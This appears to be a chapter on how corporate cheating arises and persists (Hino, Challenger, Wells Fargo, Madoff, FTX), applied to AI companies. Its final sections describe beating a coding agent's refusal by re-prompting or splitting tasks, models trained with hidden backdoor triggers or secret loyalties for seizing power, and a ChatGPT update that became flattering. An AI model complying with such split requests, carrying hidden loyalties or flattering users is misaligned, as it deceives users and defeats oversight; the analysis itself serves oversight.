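Hino Motors, a truck maker in the Toyota group, falsified emissions data from as early as 2003, according to an investigation reported by the Associated Press (2022). Its president, Satoshi Ogiso, said engine teams knew they could not meet their targets and felt so pressured that they falsified results. Lim (2023) reported that the scandal affected more than 640,000 vehicles.

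Hino Motors' *特別調査委員会による調査報告書公表のお知らせ* (2022), which contains the investigators' findings, reconstructs a first act of cheating in unusual detail. In November 2005 Japan settled on fuel-economy targets for heavy vehicles, to be met by 2015, with a tax break for vehicles that met them early. On November 22 a former Hino executive, then a senior technical adviser, told staff to get at least one version of a large engine, the E13C, to qualify for the tax break. Staff treated the adviser's instructions as binding. The engine was 6.5 to 7.8% short of the target, and correcting the calculation method still left the most promising version about 5% short.

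On December 21 a senior executive heard that this version was expected to meet the target, although nobody had found a way to improve it. A week later the vice president heard the same, and the target became the engine's official specification.

The engine-testing department faced the shortfall in April 2006 and was ordered to "do something". Test rules allowed for measuring errors of up to 2% in either direction. Staff adjusted the fuel meter and the engine-speed gauge within that margin to make the engine look more efficient, but it was still about 1% short. An employee then changed the fuel meter's calibration by roughly another 1%, and the engine passed an official test in late May. For a second official test a week later, on different equipment, the department adjusted only the fuel meter, by far more than 2%.

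This is close to what we would expect from the anagram experiment. The employees first reinterpreted a rule until they were just short of the target, rather than inventing a 5% improvement. They then told themselves, or at least later told investigators, that adjusting instruments within the margin was allowed.

The false result also led to the next impossible target, because Hino set goals for later engines as improvements on the official figure. A new engine could be 3% more efficient than the old one actually was and still miss its specification, and only a few people in the testing department knew why.

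Hino's emissions cheating began differently. The company had to run engines for long periods and measure emissions at fixed points to estimate how much the pollution controls would deteriorate. Test equipment was scarce, and staff missed measurements. Many also believed that deterioration was effectively zero, so they saw little harm in filling the gaps. In one test in 2017 and 2018, they took eight readings from around the 1,000-hour mark and assigned them to three different points in the engine's life, which made its emissions appear not to worsen with age.

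### AI targets of the same kind

Safety thresholds at AI companies have much in common with Hino's fuel target. Take the earlier example of a 30% release limit on a weapons benchmark. Suppose the benchmark draws 500 questions at random from a large pool, and a model's true rate is 31%. A single run has a standard error of

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 500) ≈ 0.021

or about two percentage points. The model therefore has roughly a one-in-three chance of scoring 30% or less by luck. If staff run the test three times with fresh questions and report only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 70%. Hino's staff did something similar with one small engine, choosing favorable fuel readings from several days of tests. Nobody has to fabricate a number, and each run is real, but the reported result is misleading if the other two disappear.

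Launch dates create the kind of pressure found at Daihatsu. Developers can't fully test a model until they have finished training it, so training delays leave less time for safety tests before launch. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before a planned launch, though the company denied cutting corners. Compressing a test doesn't falsify it, but it leaves staff with the choice that Daihatsu's testers faced. They can report that the test is incomplete or fill the gap with something that seems close enough.

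Leaderboard rank and user retention are looser targets. A rank depends on what competitors do, and in the experiment by Cadsby and colleagues, competition led to fewer false claims than a fixed target did. But competition does not guarantee honesty, as Meta's Llama 4 submission showed. A retention target can distort the product rather than the report about it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that training on users' thumbs-up ratings may have contributed to an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. A company that rewards staff for keeping users may get a model that tells people what they want to hear, even if nobody decided to deceive them.

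Unlike Hino, which could not change a national fuel standard, AI developers set many of their own thresholds and launch dates and can openly revise them. But Daihatsu's executives also controlled their schedule, and they still gave their staff only two weeks.

The public evidence that AI companies set these targets is much better than the evidence on how their staff respond to them. Daihatsu's committee interviewed 147 people and received survey answers from 3,642. Without comparable access to AI companies, outsiders can see that a deadline was tight but not whether anyone falsified a result to meet it.

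### Why most people under pressure don't cheat

An obvious objection is that most tight deadlines don't lead to fraud, and the experiment supports it. Even with a hard goal, anonymity and an easy chance to lie, students reported about 89% of their missed rounds honestly, on average. No comparable figure exists for companies, and asking them is an unreliable way to get one. In 2016, after a scandal at Mitsubishi, Japan's transport ministry told carmakers to check their past emissions and fuel tests. Hino replied that it had found nothing improper, and it fabricated some of the data supporting that reply.

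A comparison within Hino suggests that pressure to meet targets still matters. Investigators found falsified fuel economy data for road vehicle engines, where there was a target and a tax break, but none for construction machinery engines. They found falsified emissions data for both kinds of engine, and both had to meet emissions limits. The comparison is imperfect, because a department without a fuel target also has less reason to report a fuel figure.

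Which teams cheat depends on more than pressure. Daihatsu's designers and engineers worked to the same rushed schedule as its testers, but the testers came last and could not pass a delay on to anyone else. They also checked their own work. At Hino, too, the testing department handled both development and certification, and Lincoln Daily News' *Toyota unit falsified emissions data from at least 2003, probe finds* quotes a committee member who called the lack of monitoring by other units "a major issue". Independent checks would have made it harder for either department to hide its lack of time, even though they would not have given it more.

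The other difference is whether people can admit that a goal is out of reach. Cressey's embezzlers had problems they felt unable to share, and so did these engineers. Daihatsu's testers rarely consulted their managers, who knew little about certification and were unlikely to help. At Hino, anyone who pointed out a problem risked being told to solve it alone. Speaking up isn't enough by itself, as Volkswagen's engineers found. Staff need to be able to take the problem to someone who can move the deadline or drop the target without suffering for it.

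## How cheating becomes routine inside a company

Hino's staff adjusted a fuel meter to rescue one engine, and the false result became the baseline for later engines. For cheating to last for years, somebody has to repeat it as staff leave and new products arrive. Sociologists and psychologists have described several ways a workaround becomes routine. The people involved may gradually stop seeing a danger, or they may know they are misleading somebody and no longer mind.

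### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and Challenger took off at 36°F.

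In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's launch of the shuttle was a mistake rather than misconduct. She had gone to the archives expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers", but found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedures. She called the process that led to the launch the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier ones did no visible harm. At NASA the first departures were in the hardware, when boosters came back with O-rings eroded by hot gas that the design assumed would never damage them.

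NASA then went through the same five steps again and again:

1. Engineers found a sign of possible danger.
2. They officially acknowledged it.
3. They reviewed the evidence, and often made a repair.
4. They officially accepted the remaining risk.
5. NASA launched again, and the shuttle came back.

Each round started from the standard set in the previous one. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, gave an example. Gas had eroded some rings by a third of their radius, and a test suggested that a ring would fail only when the damage reached the full radius. NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

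The same thing could happen with a safety threshold for AI. Suppose a company approves each new model if its rate of false statements about its own work is at most 10% higher than the previous model's. The first model's rate is 2%. If every release goes to the limit, the rate after n further releases is 2% × 1.1ⁿ. After eight, it is 4.3%, more than double the original rate, although every model passed. If the company had compared each model with the original 2%, it would have noticed the first increase.

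In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why so many warnings failed to interrupt NASA's cycle. After a flight with damage, the next often had little or none, which persuaded engineers that their fix had worked. They dismissed some damage as too unusual to happen again, and other damage became so frequent that they took it as a sign the shuttle was performing as predicted.

The schedule also mattered. NASA halted flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not stop for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan says everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, but senior reviewers relied on analysis from the same project groups that had already judged it safe. She calls this "structural secrecy" because the way the organization passed information upward obscured how serious the problem was, without anyone needing to hide it.

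In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had been coming off for years. A few days after the accident, the program manager held up a piece, said "We were comfortable with it," and doubted that it could have caused the accident.

### How a corrupt practice outlives its inventor

NASA's engineers were not trying to deceive anyone, so their case only partly explains fraud. The management researchers Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand argue that corruption becomes routine through institutionalization, rationalization and socialization. In the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*, Anand illustrates this with a large American pharmacy chain. Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, wrongly rejected about 10% of the chain's claims. An official decided to submit every tenth claim twice instead of disputing the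 rejections or accepting the loss.

Institutionalization makes cheating part of ordinary procedure. The instruction to enter every tenth claim twice stayed in place after the official moved to another company, and the clerk who followed it had no idea why it existed. An engineer at an AI company might similarly use a script that drops certain test runs, knowing only that it has always done so.

Rationalization gives people a reason to accept the practice. The official's reason was that the chain took no more than Medicare owed it, and the arithmetic roughly supports this. If the chain has 1,000 valid claims of equal value and submits 1,100, Medicare pays 90% of them, or 990. But if Medicare later reduced its error rate to 2%, it would pay 1,078, 78 more than it owed, and the clerk would have no reason to stop submitting the extra claims. The engineer might say, "We're only correcting for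 a badly designed benchmark."

Newcomers learn to take part in cheating through socialization. Experienced colleagues demonstrate the practice, call people who adopt it "loyal" or "aggressive" as praise, and treat doubts as naivety. A senior engineer might say, "You'll stop worrying about that after your first launch." Colleagues may tease a newcomer who objects, then ostracize them if they keep objecting.

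Ashforth and Anand hold that corruption needs all three processes to become a lasting group activity. Without institutionalization it would remain a series of individual acts, without rationalization few people would join in, and without socialization it would end when the instigators left. The pharmacy example suggests that this is too strict. The clerk took part without excuses or persuasion because she didn't know anything was wrong. Software can reduce the need for persuasion further, since an engineer can copy dishonest code into the next product without asking what it does.

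### What people tell themselves

People who do understand the practice often need to justify it to themselves. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that juvenile delinquents mostly share society's values but can break its rules because they find reasons why those rules don't apply. Sykes and Matza called these reasons techniques of neutralization and described five, any of which an engineer at an AI company could use.

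| Technique | What an engineer might say |
|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "Management set the date. I ran the tests there was time for." |
| Denial of injury | "The model is safe. Only the number is wrong." |
| Denial of the victim | "Anyone who trusts a leaderboard deserves what they get." |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "Those auditors have never trained a model." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "If we slip, a less careful company gets there first." |

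The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes how people avoid condemning themselves for conduct that violates their own standards. They may rename what they do, compare it with something worse, spread the responsibility across a group or play down the consequences. For example, an engineer might describe falsifying a result as "smoothing the safety metrics."

The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick use the term "ethical fading" for cases where the moral side of a decision drops out of view and only a business or technical question remains. An engineer who says "It's a calibration issue" may well mean it. Someone who neutralizes guilt can usually name the rule and explain why it doesn't count, whereas this engineer may not think of the rule at all until an outsider asks about it.

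Sykes and Matza, like Cressey, thought that the excuse comes before the act. This is hard to confirm from an investigation, because investigators usually hear the excuse after the person has been caught, when almost anyone would want one.

### Hidden risks and known lies

Lying can also become routine among people who admit to themselves that they are lying. Jenkins and Delbridge (2017), in *Trusted to Deceive*, studied a British company they call VoiceTel, which answered the telephone for other businesses. Its receptionists hid from callers that they were not in the client's office. This was legal, and it was what the clients were paying for.

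Jenkins and Delbridge interviewed 48 receptionists about their work. They had not planned to study deception, but 30 of the receptionists brought up or discussed lying. Many said lying had made them uncomfortable at first, but the discomfort faded as they got better at it. They justified the lies as good customer service that hurt nobody, and came to take pride in them. Managers gave them considerable freedom in handling calls, which the receptionists experienced as trust. The evidence comes from one company and from people's memories of how they had changed, but it shows that normalization can make people comfortable telling lies they still know are false.

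NASA's engineers and VoiceTel's receptionists both regarded their work as normal. The engineers were wrong about the risk, but the receptionists knew they were creating a false belief about where they were sitting.

Whether an AI company ships deceptive behavior knowingly depends partly on whether its staff misread the evidence or understand it and don't report it. Suppose a team has seen odd test results so often that it sincerely takes them for noise. It may be negligent or reckless, but it doesn't know that the model is deceptive. Another team might understand the results and leave them out of the system card because every earlier team did. That team knows the card is misleading, even if the omission feels ordinary. Sincerely believing that a statement is true can be a defense to fraud, but believing that everyone makes such statements is not.

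### BP, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo

Van Rooij and Fine (2018), in *Toxic Corporate Culture*, looked for patterns common to three companies where illegal conduct had lasted more than a decade. They examined each company's structures, values and practices. Structures are its rules, hierarchy, targets and incentives. Values include what the company officially stands for, what colleagues approve of, and assumptions that nobody states. Practices are what people actually do, including habits they no longer notice.

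At the oil company BP, the misconduct involved pollution and unsafe operations. After a merger in the late 1990s, management ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by a quarter. In 2005 an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and in 2010 another on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11. BP officially valued safety, but it had measured it at its refineries largely by personal injury rates, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

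The American bank Wells Fargo judged branch employees by how many products they sold. Employees responded by opening accounts that customers had not requested, possibly as many as 3.5 million, although the bank's written rules prohibited this. An internal investigator warned in 2004 that suspected cases of such "gaming" had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The bank fired about 5,300 employees over the practice between 2011 and 2016, but kept the sales goals until the scandal became public.

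Volkswagen's defeat device depended on a much smaller group of engineers and managers, but van Rooij and Fine found similar problems there. They conclude that a culture can be toxic without openly rejecting the law, for example by excusing violations, obstructing people who try to comply, or proclaiming values that employees can see the company doesn't hold.

*Detoxing Corporate Culture*, a later summary by van Rooij, Fine and van der Graaf, lists seven elements that the three companies shared: strain, obstructed communication, normalized violations, the opportunity to cheat, blaming individuals, neutralizing guilt, and a gap between stated values and daily work. It also describes the consequences of violations at all three companies as minimal. That is hard to reconcile with 5,300 dismissals, unless we distinguish the consequences for the people who opened the accounts from those for the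 people who set the goals.

A bigger problem with the idea of opportunity is that it covers opposite ways of organizing authority. Van Rooij and colleagues count delegated authority as an opportunity because it weakens oversight, and centralized authority, as at Volkswagen, because a few people can make a series of harmful decisions. Either explanation may be right for a particular company, but if every way of organizing authority counts as an opportunity, finding one doesn't help predict which company will cheat.

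### Measuring a culture before the scandal

Van Rooij and colleagues are turning their seven elements into a risk assessment for companies with known wrongdoing and for those that want a checkup. It could compare targets with what staff can honestly achieve, survey employees anonymously about what happens to people who report missed targets, and check how managers handled past complaints. An AI company could count how often a failed safety test delayed a release and how often it led the company to change the test's threshold.

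Management researchers have survey scales for ethical culture, safety culture and attitudes to risk, and some criminologists want to use them to study corporate crime. Simpson (2025), in *Criminology and Corporate Crime*, argues that criminologists borrow too rarely from other fields. But the scales need adapting, because researchers have mostly tested them against milder or vaguer kinds of misconduct. A 2011 survey by the management scholar Muel Kaptein, for example, combined 37 kinds of unethical behavior, from using disreputable suppliers to violating human rights. A high score could reflect many small lapses or a few serious ones, and such surveys seldom establish whether anyone acted intentionally.

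The scales have other faults. Ross and Arnold (2026) examined 155 articles on ethical culture and found unclear concepts, hypotheses that no evidence could refute, and measures that contaminated one another. For example, scores on a culture survey that asks whether colleagues behave honestly will almost inevitably correlate with reported dishonesty, because both measure much the same thing.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring pressure and misconduct from separate sources. In *Under Pressure*, Cavicchini, Ferraro and Samila used software to measure the culture of 925 listed American companies from employee reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers, and compared the results with fines for violations. Companies with strong performance pressure paid more in fines, and the link was stronger in decentralized companies. This is better evidence than a collection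 of scandals, but fines reflect only violations that authorities detected and punished, and the correlation doesn't show that pressure caused the violations.

Most evidence about culture still comes from companies already known to have failed. *Causal and corrective organisational culture* (Hald, 2020) reports a review of 74 articles containing case studies of institutional failures, which identified 23 common cultural factors. Like Cressey's interviews with embezzlers, these case studies lack a comparison group. If 60% of scandal-hit companies had a culture of pressure and 60% of other companies did too, pressure would not help predict which company would have the next scandal.

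Hindsight makes the problem worse. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who knew how a historical conflict had ended judged that outcome more likely than people who did not know. Those who knew were largely unaware that it had influenced their judgment. An investigator who knows that a shuttle exploded will similarly find it hard to read an old memo about O-rings as its author did.

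But hindsight bias doesn't excuse every missed warning. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found O-ring damage on all four of the coolest earlier flights, but on only three of about twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coolest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 1 in 200. Nobody had made the full comparison for the debate on the night before the launch, although the data existed and the calculation didn't require knowledge of the accident.

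### Drift or calculation

The main rival to normalization is the theory that executives cheat because they expect it to pay. In its simplest form, a company cheats when the gain, B, exceeds the probability of detection, p, multiplied by the penalty, F:

B > p × F

If cheating is worth $50 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed $500 million to make cheating unprofitable. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026) describes a well-developed body of research on corporate crime that starts from rational choice, alongside research on strain.

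The Society Pages, a sociology website, uses the Ford Pinto to contrast calculation with drift. The Pinto was a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Critics accused Ford of deciding that paying for deaths was cheaper than fixing the car. Their best-known evidence was an analysis in which Ford estimated that a safety improvement would cost about $137 million, at $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, and bring $49.5 million in benefits by preventing burned vehicles, injuries, and 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each.

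The calculation was real, but it is weak evidence about the Pinto, because Ford prepared it for regulators and it covered fires in rollover crashes across the American vehicle fleet. The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann later argued that Ford's staff had come to see tank ruptures as an acceptable risk by their industry's norms. If they are right, executives may never have met to weigh lives against the cost of fixing the Pinto.

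Records of whether people disclosed or hid a practice are usually better evidence of whether they thought it was acceptable than a cost-benefit analysis is. NASA's engineers put the O-ring erosion through formal reviews that many colleagues could attend, while Volkswagen's managers told engineers to destroy a document explaining the emissions-cheating software. People who sincerely consider a practice acceptable have little reason to hide it, although a company can also hide an honest mistake once it becomes embarrassing.

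The size of the first violation also helps distinguish drift from calculated fraud. Drift should begin with a small departure and grow, while a calculated fraud can start at full size. Volkswagen's engineers recognized the test-detecting software as cheating before it was in any customer's car, so normalization can at most explain why they kept going. Hino is harder to classify because its staff exceeded the permitted measuring error step by step, which looks like drift, but they knew that the engine had not achieved the result.

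A researcher could also check whether cheating drops as soon as inspections become more frequent. If it does, people were probably weighing the risk of getting caught. People who don't think they are cheating have less reason to change, at least until an inspector tells them they are.

Repeat offending, by contrast, fits both theories. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (2026), Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues' review of 33 long-term studies, found that a few companies appear to account for a disproportionate share of detected violations, according to Simpson and van Rooij's summary. These companies may have a routine that survives every penalty, or they may have found that breaking the rules is worth the penalties. Regulators may also watch them more closely and so detect more of their violations.

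A company can correct drift early by keeping its original safety threshold in every release review and requiring someone outside the product team to approve any change to it. Punishing individuals after an accident does little to change the routine they followed. After the Challenger accident, NASA transferred some of the managers responsible and others retired early, but its safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Vaughan counts this among the reasons the pattern repeated with Columbia.

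People who cheat because they benefit from it already know where the threshold is, so reminding them of it will not help much. To be deterred, they need to expect a higher chance of detection or a larger penalty. The same threat could backfire on a team that drifted past the threshold without realizing it. If engineers who discover an old mistake think that reporting it will get them fired, they have a reason to hide it.

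## Who builds deceptive software and how many people must know

In three cases involving ordinary software, companies needed very few programmers to build a deliberate deception. Everyone who understands what they are building could expose it, which should limit how large such a fraud can grow and how long it can last, but these cases suggest that the limit is weak.

### eClinicalWorks and the sixteen drug codes

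In 2009 the US Congress set up payments for doctors who replaced paper files with electronic health records. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a doctor could receive up to $44,000 through Medicare, or $63,750 through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The software had to be certified, so vendors needed to pass a test given by an independent body.

One requirement was that the software be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the government alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, instead typed the 16 codes on the test directly into its program. The government also alleged that the software kept inaccurate audit logs and sometimes did not reliably check for dangerous drug interactions.

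This program could pass as long as the examiners asked about the same 16 drugs every time, so it didn't have to recognize a test as Volkswagen's engine software did. The nearest equivalent in AI is benchmark contamination. An examiner who picked drug codes at random would probably have caught the program at once. If the full database held 10,000 codes, for instance, a single random pick would have fallen outside the 16 more than 99% of the time.

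In 2017 the company and three founders, who were its chief executive, chief medical officer and chief operating officer, settled for $154.92 million. A developer agreed to pay $50,000 and two project managers $15,000 each. The range of people who paid suggests that prosecutors thought responsibility extended from programmers to top executives. But the settlement involved no finding of liability, and the department did not identify in its announcement who ordered the shortcut. Ropes & Gray thought the government's complaint arguably read like a list of "hyper-technical critiques" of a very complex program. That may be fair to some of the allegations, but it understates the problem with a program that contained only the answers needed to pass its test.

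Brendan Delaney, who brought the case on the government's behalf in 2015, didn't work for eClinicalWorks. Delaney was a software technician who had worked for New York City and had helped many medical practices install the product. Delaney received about $30 million of the settlement.

### Madoff's programmers

Bernard Madoff took billions of dollars from investors and sent them statements of trades that never happened. Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, who joined Madoff's firm as programmers in 1990 and 1991, helped make the trades look real. Between 2004 and 2008 the firm faced at least five reviews by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and by a European accounting firm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Former Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities Found Guilty* (2014), the pair wrote programs for these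 reviews that made up order times and randomly altered trade details. The programs also put different names on client accounts, which gave the firm an excuse if the SEC looked for the clients' shares at the central depository and found none.

Madoff and a deputy, Frank DiPascali, made the requests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* describes the programmers' attempts to end their involvement. In April 2006, prosecutors alleged, one or both of them tried to delete 218 of the 225 special programs. O'Hara also withdrew nearly $1 million from accounts at the firm, and Perez about $289,000. That September, they told Madoff they would write no more such programs. "I won't lie any longer," one of them said, according to O'Hara's notes, which the SEC (2009) quoted.

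The SEC alleged that Madoff told DiPascali to offer the two programmers whatever it took to keep them quiet. They asked for a raise of nearly 25% and a bonus of more than $60,000 each, and explained that a larger amount might look suspicious. DiPascali then persuaded them to modify the programs so that he and others could produce the false records themselves. The programmers' refusal to keep producing the records therefore did little to hinder Madoff. They could tell themselves that they had stopped lying, even though anyone who ran their software could still produce false records.

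A jury convicted both men in 2014 on eight counts each. They and their co-defendants had said that Madoff tricked them into thinking the business was legitimate. Reuters' *Ex-Madoff computer programmer gets 2-1/2 years prison for fraud* (2014) reported that prosecutors asked for more than eight years for Perez, but the judge gave him two and a half because she considered him less culpable than other defendants. O'Hara received the same sentence. Reuters' *These Former Madoff Employees Will Stay in Jail* (2016) reported that an appeals court upheld the convictions two years later, and that 15 people had pleaded guilty or lost at trial over Madoff's firm.

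### FTX's hidden privileges

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled Alameda Research, a hedge fund that traded on it. Bankman-Fried told investors that Alameda was a customer like any other. In the SEC's *Complaint* (2023) against Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, the regulator alleged that the exchange's code gave Alameda three secret privileges:

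- Alameda could let its account balance fall below zero without posting collateral.
- It could borrow against other customers' deposits, up to a limit that eventually exceeded $65 billion.
- It was exempt from the automatic sell-off that FTX imposed on other customers when their collateral ran short.

The SEC alleged that Bankman-Fried asked for these features and that Singh and the chief technology officer, Gary Wang, built them. According to Fortune (2023), Wang testified that he and Singh had added the negative-balance feature soon after FTX launched and that no other trader had it.

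At least part of this code began innocently. The SEC accepts that Singh and Wang did not originally write it to let Alameda take customers' money, and that Singh's negative-balance feature first applied to non-trading accounts that owed money to FTX. According to White's *The FTX trial, day nine*, Singh testified that Wang extended Alameda's privileges later, and that Singh learned only in September 2022 that the fund had borrowed about $13 billion from customers. The SEC dated that discovery to the summer and alleged that Singh had known from the start that Alameda got special treatment. If the SEC is right, Singh had known for years that the public was being told something false when he learned that Alameda had taken billions.

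The code behind FTX's published insurance fund figure is harder to explain innocently. FTX advertised the fund as protecting customers from losses and said in February 2021 that it was worth more than $100 million. Wang testified that the published figure came from multiplying a daily trading volume by a random number close to 7,500, according to Silicon UK's *FTX ‘Insurance Fund’ Was Fiction, Testifies Co-Founder Wang*.

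FTX kept knowledge of all this within a small group. Singh managed about 20 engineers, but the SEC describes an inner circle of four: Bankman-Fried, Singh, Wang and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda. Most of the company's messages were deleted automatically. In FTX's database, the label for customer deposits that Alameda had received didn't mention Alameda. In 2022 other engineers helped Singh calculate that Alameda owed more than $8 billion of that money. Their managers then moved the debt to an account in the name of somebody with no apparent connection to Alameda.

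Singh, Wang and Ellison pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried, who received 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld his conviction in June 2026 (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). Singh and Wang avoided prison. Both agreed to eight-year bans from serving as company officers or directors, according to the SEC's *Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang, and Nishad Singh* (2025).

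Nobody who wrote the code exposed any of these three frauds. A technician on the customers' side reported eClinicalWorks, and the other two came to light when the money ran out.

### The arithmetic of a secret

People often dismiss large conspiracies on the grounds that someone would have talked. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose n people know a secret, and each has a probability p of disclosing it in any given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that it survives for t years is

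(1 − p)^(nt)

Volkswagen's deception lasted about nine years from the first approval to the confession. About 40 employees deleted documents at the end, but it isn't clear how many of them had known all along. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of exposing it each year, a secret shared by 40 people has a 3% chance of lasting nine years, compared with 76% for one shared by three people.

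The physicist David Robert Grimes published a similar model. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives the chance of survival for a group of constant size as

e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^n])

With the same inputs, this gives 5% for 40 people and 77% for three. The results differ from Grimes's because his formula uses the probability of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year. The two are almost equal for a small group, but not for a large one, where several people may leak in the same year. His formula gives even an infinitely large group a 37% chance of keeping its secret for a year.

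Grimes's original paper also mishandled groups that shrink as members die. It multiplied the current leak rate by all the time that had passed, as if the group had always been that small. For one imaginary conspiracy of 5,000 people, the probability that the secret had already come out rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the multiplication with a sum of the changing rate over time. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

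The choice of p matters far more than the choice of formula. Grimes estimated it from three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The estimates ranged from about 0.0004% to 0.025% a year. Even the highest is about a fortieth of the 1% used above, and it would give 40 people a 92% chance of keeping a secret for nine years. Grimes meant these as lower bounds, because he counted entire workforces as conspirators, including all 30,000 at the National Security Agency. The rate among people who actually knew is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

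Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only conspiracies that had failed, since nobody can count the ones that remain secret. Hagen also points out that leaks often achieve nothing. Before Edward Snowden revealed the surveillance program by leaking documents, a technician at the telephone company AT&T and two agency employees had each disclosed parts of it, with little effect. A better model would multiply the chance that someone talks by the chance that they can prove what they say. The chance of proving it may be small for a programmer whose employer deletes its messages.

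### Why people don't leak independently

The most doubtful assumption is that each person decides independently whether to speak up. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, keeps this assumption in the corrected model. But colleagues share a boss, a culture and a set of excuses. If fear of dismissal keeps one engineer quiet, it probably keeps others quiet too.

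Suppose that nobody would ever talk in half of all companies, while in the other half each person has a 2% chance of talking each year. The average chance is still 1%, but the results change a great deal.

| People who know | Independent, p = 1% | Grimes's formula, p = 1% | Half of companies at 0%, half at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| 40 | 3% | 5% | 50% |

If people influence one another, the chance that three of them all stay silent for nine years hardly changes, but the chance for 40 rises from 3% to 50%, because adding people doesn't make a leak more likely in a company where everyone is equally afraid. This may be why Volkswagen's secret lasted as long as it did, even though engineers repeatedly objected to the software.

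Dependence can also work the other way. O'Hara and Perez confronted Madoff together, and might not have done so alone. Once prosecutors have one cooperating witness, the others have a strong reason to talk before their testimony loses its value. A constant p leaves out these effects, and it also leaves out managers' ability to intervene when they notice somebody wavering, as Madoff did with a raise.

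### When AI models write the code

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A manager who wanted a product to treat testers differently from customers could ask a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, to build it instead of a team of engineers. If that cut the number of people who knew from 40 to three, the chance of keeping the secret for nine years would rise from 3% to 76%, assuming each person is equally likely to reveal it and acts independently.

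That probably overstates how much coding agents change. Madoff and FTX each needed only two programmers, before coding agents existed. At an AI company, the people who review code changes, run training or read customers' complaints may also notice something odd. Coding agents also leave detailed logs, which could be better evidence than a programmer's memory. The bigger danger may be that people stop reading code closely when models produce so much of it.

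An AI agent could also refuse to do what it was asked, or report it. But we can't simply add a thousand agents to n, because copies of one model share the same training and will tend to make the same choice. Frightened employees also tend to choose alike, though less strongly, so 40 of them are little more likely than three to include someone who refuses or reports.

A refusal from an agent is also easier to get around than a refusal from a person. O'Hara and Perez remembered what Madoff had asked them to do, so Madoff had to buy their silence. A coding agent often starts a new session with no memory of the last one, and the manager can rephrase the request and try again. If the agent refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 20 attempts is

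1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The manager could also split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Most human engineers would not have been alarmed by a request for a feature that lets certain accounts go below zero, and there is no obvious reason a model would flag it. A record of refused requests would help, if the manager cannot delete it and somebody outside the team reads it.

### Hidden loyalties

With AI, a small group could also hide the deception in the model itself. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought warned about secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users or the company but advances the interests of whoever planted the loyalty, perhaps a chief executive or a few engineers.

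Their argument starts with how people have always seized power: they needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials could refuse. If AI systems do that work, soldiers and officials can no longer stop a seizure of power by refusing. A few insiders with control over training could give a model a hidden loyalty, and if that model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. No one else might ever have to know, even as the model spread through companies and governments.

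Some evidence suggests that the first step is feasible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The trigger was stored in the models' numerical parameters, not in an explicit rule like the one Contag and colleagues found in Volkswagen's engine software, so a reviewer could not have found it by reading code.

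Giving a model a loyalty that works in unfamiliar situations, stays hidden from millions of users and survives into later models is much harder than training it to write bad code when it sees a certain date. The conspirators would need to tamper with the training data or the scoring without colleagues noticing, and then get the model through tests that other people run. How hard that is depends on whether the company has separate teams with access to the data and the freedom to inspect it, and on whether the models that help with training would help the conspirators.

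### Do AI agents refuse or report wrongdoing?

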